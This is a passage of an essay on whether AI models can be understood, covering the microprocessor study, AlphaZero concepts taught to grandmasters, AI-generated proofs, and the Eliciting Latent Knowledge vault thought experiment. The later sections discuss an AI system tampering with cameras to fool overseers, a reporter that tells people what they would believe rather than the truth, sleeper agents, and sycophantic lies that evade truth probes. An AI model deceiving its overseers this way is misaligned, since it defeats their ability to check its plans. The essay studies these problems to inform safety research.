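But Jonas and Kording had the same advantages. They could see every transistor, change any of them and rerun the game, and their simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second it modelled. They still did not recover the chip's design. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raised this problem for artificial networks. Researchers can know a network's connections, activity, learning rule and all its training data, and still not know what would count as understanding it.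 *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recognises the advantages of access but describes interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework for them.

The microprocessor study is good evidence that complete data isn't enough, but much weaker evidence that interpretability will fail, because the chip is understandable. Jonas and Kording also suggest what would have helped, and interpretability researchers already have some of it.

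"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" says that damaging transistors would have been far more informative if the experimenters could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. They had only three games, each of which used many functions at once. Researchers routinely control what a language model processes, for example when they patch activations between two prompts that differ by one word.

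They also say that a better theory would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Nanda and colleagues succeeded with modular addition in roughly this way, because they already knew the trigonometry. The chip example gives some support to the ontology claim. If a model uses an operation that nobody has thought of, researchers cannot go looking for it, even with complete access. They would have to recognise the operation from its effects, as the first people to describe any new mechanism have to.

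A trained network may be harder to understand than the chip in one respect. A small team designed the chip in separate modules so that they could build and check it. Training does not reward a modular design, so a network's functions may overlap in ways that no engineer would choose.

The most useful lesson from the chip is to test methods on systems whose workings are already known. Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists have little evidence that their common tools work, and should try them on artificial networks first. Interpretability methods need similar checks. In the dispute over group multiplication, interventions seemed to support an account that did not fit the network, much as damaging the chip seemed to reveal transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

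### The complex-systems argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that attempts to explain AI models part by part will fail even with better methods. They classify AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and the whole has properties that the components lack. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron.

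They also note that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If a description that short could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably build a much smaller model that does the same thing. Any explanation short enough to use will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

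This is a convincing argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but explanations can be longer than a paragraph. Engineers understand the MOS 6502 without keeping all 3,510 of its transistors in mind at once, because they can move between levels of description and look up the details. Many safety questions also require much less than a summary of the model. For example, whether a model is trying to deceive its user has a short answer however large the model is, although that answer may be difficult to find.

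Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. One early method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, but a 2020 paper found that replacing parts of the network with random values barely changed the method's results. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Together with the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, these cases are good evidence that researchers have often believed explanations too quickly.

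However, Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far when they call the returns "roughly nonexistent". The returns are modest, but the account of modular addition revealed progress in training that ordinary tests missed, and tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic showed that the model's own explanation was wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and take this as a sign that individual parts reveal little. This is weak evidence about what the layers do, because a system with backups can survive the loss of a part that normally does important work.

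Their alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. That is still a form of interpretability, so their argument is against the field's most ambitious goal and supports the more modest ones. But their worry about unusual cases applies to representation engineering too, because a pattern that tracks honesty in most conversations can fail in an unusual one, as steering vectors often do.

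### Computational irreducibility

A more mathematical version of the argument is that some systems cannot be predicted by any shortcut. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. A computationally irreducible system has no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. In some cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow one simple rule, changing a single cell at the start can alter the whole later pattern.

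Some sceptics argue that even perfect knowledge of an advanced AI model would not predict its behaviour once it interacts with the world, because that behaviour also depends on surroundings nobody can specify in advance. They conclude that running the model under safe conditions will reveal more than studying its internals. They cite the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain from its neurons up, which cost over a billion dollars and fell far short of its original aim. But the project lacked most of the measurements it needed and had a dispute over its management, so its failure is weak evidence about networks whose every weight is known.

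The main weakness of the argument is that a system can be unpredictable in detail and still predictable in the ways that matter. Someone who knows how a strong chess program works cannot name its next move without running it, but can predict that it will beat a beginner. An ecologist may not know which tree will fill a gap in a forest, but can estimate the forest's overall mix of species. People predict each other's behaviour from rough ideas about goals and habits. Shiu and colleagues' fly model has crude neurons and ignores much of the brain's chemistry, but it correctly predicted that activating certain cells would make real flies extend the proboscis.

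Defenders of the irreducibility argument accept that rough models can reliably make limited predictions. They doubt that a rough model can capture an intention to deceive, because they suspect that it depends on fine details, as sex drive depends on many interacting genes. Biologists learned what sex drive is for by studying how animals behave and reproduce, and reading the genes would have been a very slow way to find out. The detector for sleeper agents needed only a single direction, which is evidence against the defenders' view, though only for behaviour that researchers had planted.

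They also warn that an explanation tested in one setting may fail in another. This is a serious problem, but every science that relies on simplified models has it to some degree. Such models work well under new conditions in chemistry but often fail in ecology. Interpretability is like chemistry in that its experiments can be repeated exactly, but like ecology in that it studies systems with a vast number of interacting parts. Running the AI model to see what it does has the same problem, because its behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

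## Superhuman chess and mathematics taught to experts

Chess and mathematics test the comprehension claim better than the microprocessor and modular addition do, because machines now outperform the best human chess players and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. People already understood the microprocessor and the trigonometry behind modular addition, so those cases don't show whether people can understand something that only a machine has worked out.

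Understanding a machine can mean verifying that its result is right, understanding afterwards why it is right, or reading the reasoning inside the network as it happens. A person can do one of these without being able to do another. For example, a referee can check every line of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true, and a student who understands the proof may still not know how anyone thought of it.

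### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before the program moves, a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network. They defined 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had turned ideas such as king safety into formulas. They trained probes for these concepts at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. As a check, they also trained probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels.

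Many of the concepts became readable after about 32,000 training steps. The network had also learned roughly what the pieces are worth. McGrath and colleagues predicted its estimate of the result, v, from nothing but the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece:

v ≈ tanh(w₁·pawns + w₂·knights + w₃·bishops + w₄·rooks + w₅·queens + b)

where tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. After 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, on which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight or bishop three.

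Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, examined games between early versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. The version from 32,000 training steps had won all 100 games against the version from 16,000, which he attributed to the weaker version's crude sense of piece values. He thought king safety explained most of the next improvement. Measurements on the network showed these concepts developing in a similar order. An expert could therefore explain in ordinary chess terms why one version was stronger than another, although the strongest version he examined was only about an eighth of the way through training.

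Early in AlphaZero's training, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network with a probe, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. This could be the start of the decline in interpretability that Olah forecast. But the probe only tests for Stockfish's formula, and AlphaZero may have come to represent threats in a better way.

Some mismatches have ordinary explanations. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 positions where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suspect the network looks slightly ahead, because AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange while Stockfish's continues to the end. There was a larger gap when they split the activations into factors without using labels, as most of the factors in the later layers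 remained unexplained.

### Searching for what only the machine knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, later appeared in a journal in revised form as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They call what the machine knows M and what humans know H. The overlap, M ∩ H, includes concepts such as the value of a queen. They were looking for concepts in M − H, which only the machine knows and which probes trained on human labels therefore cannot find.

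They first looked for signs that M − H contains anything. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, although the two sets of positions were about equally varied. This is weak evidence, because a direction need not be a concept, and two of the four layers they measured showed almost no difference.

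To find individual concepts, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They assumed that a chosen line contains more of some concept, and that the concept is a direction v in the network's activations. The direction then has to satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of the rejected one. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among the vectors that satisfy the conditions, the method takes the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which favours vectors with few nonzero entries. (Taken literally, the published conditions would also accept a vector of zeros, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap.)

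Suppose each activation had only three numbers:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 2) | (1, 6, 1) |

Only the first number is higher in the chosen line at both steps. With a minimum gap of 1, the method returns v = (1, 0, 0), which selects only that number. An activation in layer 19 has 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several rejected ones to reduce the risk of finding a meaningless vector. They also used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

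Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another AI could learn them. They collected more positions that satisfied the same conditions. They then chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the others. Students taught this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

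They then tested the remaining concepts for novelty. They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in human games and from the main directions in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

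The study kept only concepts that were teachable, so it cannot show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero knows. It also does not show that the discarded concepts are beyond people. Schut and colleagues attribute the discarding of 97.6 percent to the requirement for a student that did not already know the concept, so many discarded vectors may represent things that weaker versions knew too. Only vectors that are too difficult for people would support the comprehension claim, and nobody has separated these from the familiar and useless ones to find out how many there are.

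### Four grandmasters

The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw a name or description of any concept.

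All four did better afterwards:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Percentages | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 38 to 44 | 1 |

With so few puzzles, each is worth 6 to 8 percentage points. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before, and the four players together went from 13 correct answers to 24. (The journal version lists 15 final puzzles for the fourth player, but its reported gain of 6 points fits 16.)

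Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. If it were correct, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gain. Performance rose on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Since players can only gain or lose whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice that, but a cruder test that counts only rises and falls gives weaker evidence against chance. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would go in the same direction about 11 percent of the time.

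A more serious problem is that the experiment with grandmasters had no control group. The players might have improved because the final puzzles were easier, or because they had got used to the type of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also mention that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely for players who always search for unusual ideas. The study could have tested these explanations by having a second group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles between the two tests. It made a similar comparison for the AI students.

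The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking and suspect that players fell back on more familiar strategies. These players had at least thought of AlphaZero's move, though they may not have understood why it was best.

The preprint concludes that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The journal version treats the experiment as a proof of concept, and 11 extra puzzles can't support a stronger claim.

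### A concept learned and a concept missed

One grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting small weaknesses. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The seemingly wasted move tempts Black to advance the pawn, which leaves the black king less protected.

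The difference matters several moves later, in one continuation where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This trade normally loses, since a queen is worth nine points and the other two pieces six together. Here it leaves White better if the black pawn is on its new square, but lost if the pawn is on its original square. The grandmaster saw the point of the detour after studying AlphaZero's analysis and called the bishop move "clever".

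In the final phase, the same player found a bishop move that forces a black rook into a passive position before White plays on the other side of the board. In another puzzle, the player found a bishop move for Black that prevents an important pawn advance. Both plans restrict the opponent first. This is reasonable evidence that the player had learned something general, but two puzzles are not enough to establish exactly what. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what the positions have in common or why they form a single concept for AlphaZero.

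Strong players are familiar with each part of the plan, tempting pawns forward and sacrificing a queen. They were surprised by the combination and by the position in which AlphaZero used it. This case is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the ontology claim, but it leaves open whether AlphaZero also has concepts with no familiar parts.

A grandmaster failed to learn another concept, which involves gaining space instead of recovering lost material. In the first phase, the player found AlphaZero's pawn move in one puzzle but missed an important queen move in the plan behind it. In the final phase, AlphaZero advanced an edge pawn when most players would have tried to win back material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept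 pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position.

The grandmaster could describe the move and the argument against it, but lacked AlphaZero's judgement of how much space is worth compared with material. That judgement may come from playing millions of games, and a few examples may not be enough to teach it. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples, but their experiment cannot show which.

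### Proofs that nobody has read

A grandmaster who disagrees with AlphaZero may not be able to prove which of them is right. Mathematicians can often settle such a disagreement by having a computer check a proof in Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to understand the proof, as in the Riemann case.

In October 2026, verification outpaced human understanding across much of mathematics. OpenAI released 372 results produced by one of its internal models, some with Lean proofs. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who collected reactions on his blog in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) and earlier posts, wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. Verification was also incomplete, since a sign error led to the retraction of a partial result on the Hodge conjecture.

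A theorem can still tell people a great deal before they understand its proof. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables takes values between 0 and 1 and varies enough, it must depend noticeably on at least one of the variables. The average of a million coin flips depends little on any single flip, but it is consistent with the conjecture because it hardly varies. In November 2026 AI proved the conjecture. Aaronson (2026) could immediately explain in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result rules out a class of large quantum speedups, because he and Ambainis had worked out that consequence 17 years earlier.

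The mathematics of 2026 is also limited as evidence about alien concepts, because people posed the problems and so the statements were in human terms. Only the proofs could contain alien ideas. A system that chose its own questions might produce theorems whose statements are as hard to understand as their proofs.

In September, before these releases, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to the way AI companies were treating mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Terence Tao posted on his blog, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for "conceptual understanding and insight" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of understanding, because the person who solved it had usually found a new method. A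 machine's proof may also contain a new method, but the problem counts as solved even if nobody understands that method.

The declaration is about what mathematics is for, so it is not evidence that people cannot understand machine proofs. Its signatories would have little reason to ask for such understanding if they thought it impossible.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards for understanding change. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and suggests that AI proofs may also need a "village" of interpreters. The comparison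 is helpful but incomplete, because somebody understood each part of the classification when writing it. A machine can produce a proof that nobody has understood any part of, which leaves interpreters with no author to ask except the machine.

### Understanding that came later

The best evidence that experts can catch up comes from one of the OpenAI results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns equations that each fix the difference between two variables, with arithmetic that wraps around at some number p. Take p = 5 and the equations

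x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1, x₁ − x₃ = 0

The first two equations imply that x₁ − x₃ = 2, so no choice of values satisfies all three, although satisfying two is easy. The conjecture is that in large systems, finding values that satisfy at least 1 percent of the equations is NP-hard, even when some choice would satisfy 99 percent. Most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists for solving NP-hard problems.

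Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the day of the release, she told him that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help and that its central construction was "some alien craziness". She spent the following weeks studying it with the model GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture.

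By October 30 she had given two talks on the proof and was preparing to give them again. Aaronson reproduces her summary, a "mental map" for other theorists. She describes the main innovation as a new code, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". A code of this kind represents information with enough redundancy that a few checks can reveal errors, and the Hadamard code is a standard tool in her field. She also picks out smaller ideas that could be useful elsewhere, such as a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

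In little more than three weeks, experts had gone from calling the construction alien to describing it in terms their colleagues knew. This is good evidence against the claim that people cannot follow reasoning they could not have produced. Much of the initial difficulty may have come from the writing, which Moshkovitz complained about at length. But several of the people best placed to understand the proof worked on it for weeks, with AI help, while hundreds of other results waited. This points to a version of the lag claim, that if AI produces proofs faster than experts can study them, the amount of mathematics that nobody understands will keep growing, even if people could understand any particular proof.

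How companies publish results also matters. The day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman announced a faster method for deciding whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. An Anthropic model had supplied the crucial idea, and Aaronson reports that Anthropic paid the two researchers to write and announce a digested version, so readers received the explanation together with the result. This arrangement lets the company choose who explains the result, and it requires available experts.

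Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, also published a result that people had worked through first. The problem is to connect all the points of a network as cheaply as possible. Suppose links between four towns have these costs:

A–B 1, B–C 2, A–C 3, C–D 4, B–D 5

A standard method goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and skips any link that would close a loop. It takes A–B and B–C, skips A–C because those towns are already connected, then takes C–D, for a total of 7. The method is simple, but sorting the links takes slightly more than linear time, so the work grows faster than the number of links. Researchers already had a linear-time method that relied on random choices, but for decades they had wanted one without randomness.

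Khanna and colleagues found one with the model GPT-6.2 Astra. In a passage that Aaronson quoted on his blog in November, they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. A Lean certificate doesn't require simplifying or clarifying. To simplify an argument, someone has to understand each part well enough to remove or replace it. So the paper is evidence of both correctness and understanding, though the evidence of understanding would be weaker if AI also did much of the simplifying. A better test would be whether the three researchers, or their readers, can use the ideas to solve a different problem without the model.

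Other researchers are combining the two approaches. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning tree result, gives new algorithms for related problems. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's models helped with some of the proofs and with the exposition, and they released Lean files for several results. Readers can rely on the computer check while they study the explanation. The check does not cover the prose, so an explanation written with AI help can still be misleading.

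These successes were also selected. Researchers chose to explain results that interested them and that they thought they could follow, much as the chess study kept only concepts that a student had learned. Nobody knows how many of the other proofs would be as accessible.

### Reading the reasoning inside the network

None of the mathematical results required anyone to examine the network that produced them. A Lean certificate verifies the proof, and Moshkovitz's map helps people understand it, but neither describes the computation that led to the model's ideas. A written proof need not present its steps in the order the model found them, or mention the approaches the model tried and dropped.

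The chess study came closer, because the concepts came from AlphaZero's activations. But the grandmasters never saw the concept vectors. They studied positions and continuations selected using those vectors, as they might study the games of another strong player. The study had no control group, so it is not clear that these lessons were better for people than a collection of AlphaZero's most surprising moves would have been.

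Schut and colleagues tried to interpret the vectors themselves by measuring how each new concept related to concepts people had already labelled. The concept one grandmaster learned was most strongly linked to gaining space for White and to recapturing pieces. The concept another player missed was linked positively to active rooks and negatively to king safety. These links fit the puzzles, where AlphaZero often accepted a less protected king, but they are closer to a list of related topics than to an explanation of how the network chose a move.

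They also tested whether such vectors affect what AlphaZero does. Adding the vector for a known strategic theme to the activations made the network better at puzzles on that theme. But they report this test only for concepts that people had already labelled, which are the easy cases. The evidence for the new concepts is that they could be taught to a weaker network. This shows that the chosen positions carry useful information, but not that AlphaZero uses those exact vectors when it plays.

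In mathematics the missing ability hardly matters, since a valid proof is valid whatever led the model to write it. In chess it matters little, because AlphaZero was trained only to win and opponents can test its moves by playing on. Most advice can't be checked in these ways. If an AI system recommended how a company should reorganise its security, no proof assistant could certify the plan, and experts might understand every argument for it without knowing whether the system had recommended it for another reason.

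## The vault thought experiment about mismatched concepts

People who cannot check an AI system's plan could ask the system what the plan will do, since it may know even if nobody else can tell. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to answer such questions honestly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, published their report. It contains the most precise version of the ontology claim.

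The thought experiment involves an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so developers train a network, the predictor, to forecast what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. A search procedure then considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

Some action sequences can make the footage look good by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. More cameras would help only until the search found a plan that fooled all of them. But the predictor could not forecast the footage correctly without accounting for the tampering, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads those activations and answers questions such as whether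 the diamond is still in the vault.

This example sets the comprehension claim aside. Nobody has to understand the plan or how the tampering works, because a "no" from the reporter is reason enough to reject the plan. The question is about an ordinary object and has a one-word answer. The remaining difficulty is translating the predictor's concepts into the human concept of a diamond.

### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

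Developers can train the reporter on cases where people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator, which finds what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The other is the human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

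| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crude photo over the lens | An obvious photo | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | The diamond | No | Yes |

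Adding cases like the last one to the training data would not help, because the people labelling them would see a diamond and answer "yes". It could even do harm. If one of 1,000 training examples is mislabelled this way, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 999, so training favours the simulator.

To make the two reporters exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, that gives probabilities for the unknown variables once some are known. Suppose a person starts out thinking there is a 99 percent chance that the diamond will be safe, a 0.9 percent chance of a theft that the camera shows, and a 0.1 percent chance of a theft that it hides. Footage of the diamond rules out the visible theft, which leaves

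probability that the diamond is safe = 99 / (99 + 0.1) = 99.9 percent

The human simulator does this calculation and answers "yes". The predictor's net includes the tampering, so its probability that the diamond is in the vault may be close to zero. If that net has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator can go through the points, find the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault.

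Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not reason this neatly. But they want a training method that works whatever the predictor is like inside, so they reject a method if it fails in even one possible case, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but they are much weaker evidence that it would fail on an actual model.

### Three strategies and their counterexamples

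One strategy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then reports what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check only 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training, so the developers can penalize it.

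The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It is correct in every training case where the direct translator is correct, because a human operator can use only tricks that people can understand. If the AI system later tampers with the camera through a physical effect that people don't know about, this reporter will still report that the diamond is safe.

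The next strategy is to expand what people understand. AI assistants could help them do science until they understand everything the predictor has learned, and human operators could then create training cases that use this knowledge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object to the resources this strategy could require. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in whatever way reduces its errors, and nothing requires the results to be easy to explain. A network that predicts how proteins fold could take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. With limited compute, the predictor could therefore still use knowledge beyond the best science that people and their assistants can do.

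Developers could also leave the data alone and penalise the bad reporter for its structure. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs to know where to find a few facts. A penalty on complexity should then favour the translator:

quantity to minimise = errors on training questions + λ · complexity of the reporter

Neither reporter makes errors, so the simpler one wins. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays the same as predictors improve. But the translator may have to become more complex with every step that separates the predictor's concepts from ours, such as from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. The simulator could eventually become the simpler of the two.

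Penalising computing time has a similar problem, as does rewarding answers given at an early stage of the predictor's calculation. Suppose a competent robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently and then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber has not yet decided whether to take it. A reward for early answers would favour that reporter.

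The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera. The counterexample is a reporter that randomises its behaviour, so its answers vary without being honest.

### A predictor with no concept of a diamond

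All these strategies are easier if some part of the predictor corresponds to the diamond. The worst case is a predictor whose best model of the world has no such part. Christiano and colleagues reach this case by imagining that people adopt the predictor's Bayes net to label the data. If the new net no longer includes "diamond" and "robber", people could use it to forecast the footage but would not know how to answer a question about the diamond.

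The predictor might, for example, represent only atoms, with a diamond being a pattern among them. Christiano and colleagues think such a clean mismatch is unlikely and worry more about messy ones, in which the predictor's internal steps do not look like concepts at all. They also describe a system that forecasts society over long periods using alien principles that do not involve any individual's beliefs or desires.

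Even then, the predictor would still have the human concept in some form. They count a case as a failure only if the predictor understands the question, and they take it to understand if it can predict how people use words like "diamond". It could therefore have a good model of what people say and believe about diamonds while representing the diamond itself with different concepts. A researcher who searched its activations for the human concept might find it in this model of people, which is the human simulator.

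Christiano and colleagues think people might not be stuck. They compare the situation to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our own world, with a way to display it as video. Working out the simulation's laws from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to familiar things might take only a few years, because the right match could suddenly look obvious. But they have no procedure for recognising the right match in every case.

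This makes the ontology claim precise without showing that it is true of real systems, which depends on whether different learners tend to form the same concepts. According to the report, the mismatch could be 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar questions

A probe that reads from a model's activations whether a statement is true is a very simple reporter. In 2022 Burns and colleagues found a way to train one without human labels, by relying on logical consistency. The probe gives a statement a probability p₊ of being true and its opposite a probability p₋, and training minimises

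(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Because the method needs no labels, it could in principle work on questions that no person can answer.

But consistency alone does not identify the truth. Someone fooled by the fake footage believes that the diamond is in the vault and that "the diamond is not in the vault" is false, so the human simulator is just as consistent as the direct translator. The formula also gives the same total if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so researchers need another way to tell which of the probe's two answers means "true".

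Probes trained with labels also have problems. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that probes trained on plain statements fail on statements containing "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple facts separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on the negated versions was about 0, so it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. It may have detected whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in the false statement "Paris is not in France". The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers, so the near-perfect scores on plain statements could not be used to predict which layers would fail.

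Other results are more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalised reasonably well with limited supervision, and suggests that they are promising for eliciting latent knowledge. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on Llama-3.3-70B using any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. However, these probes missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. This is worrying because sycophantic lying is one of the kinds of dishonesty tested that most resemble the human simulator.

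A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so the model does have a direction that covers sycophancy. But researchers needed labelled examples of sycophancy to find it, and they can't label tampering that nobody can detect. The gap also depends on training. Probes transferred between sycophancy and the five types of truth much better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat models made from them.

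*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the situation in the vault by testing a task that models do better than people. The method uses no human labels. It looks for a set of answers in which the model can predict each one from the others, then trains the model on that set. Five annotators got 60 percent of the test questions right, while the model trained this way got 80 percent, as high as a model trained on the correct answers. This is good evidence that developers can sometimes bring out knowledge that their own labels would miss.

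In the same work, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method failed because nothing about the sun stands out in the model's idea of a good poem. An unsupervised method tends to find whatever distinction is most prominent in the model, which may not be the one the developers want.

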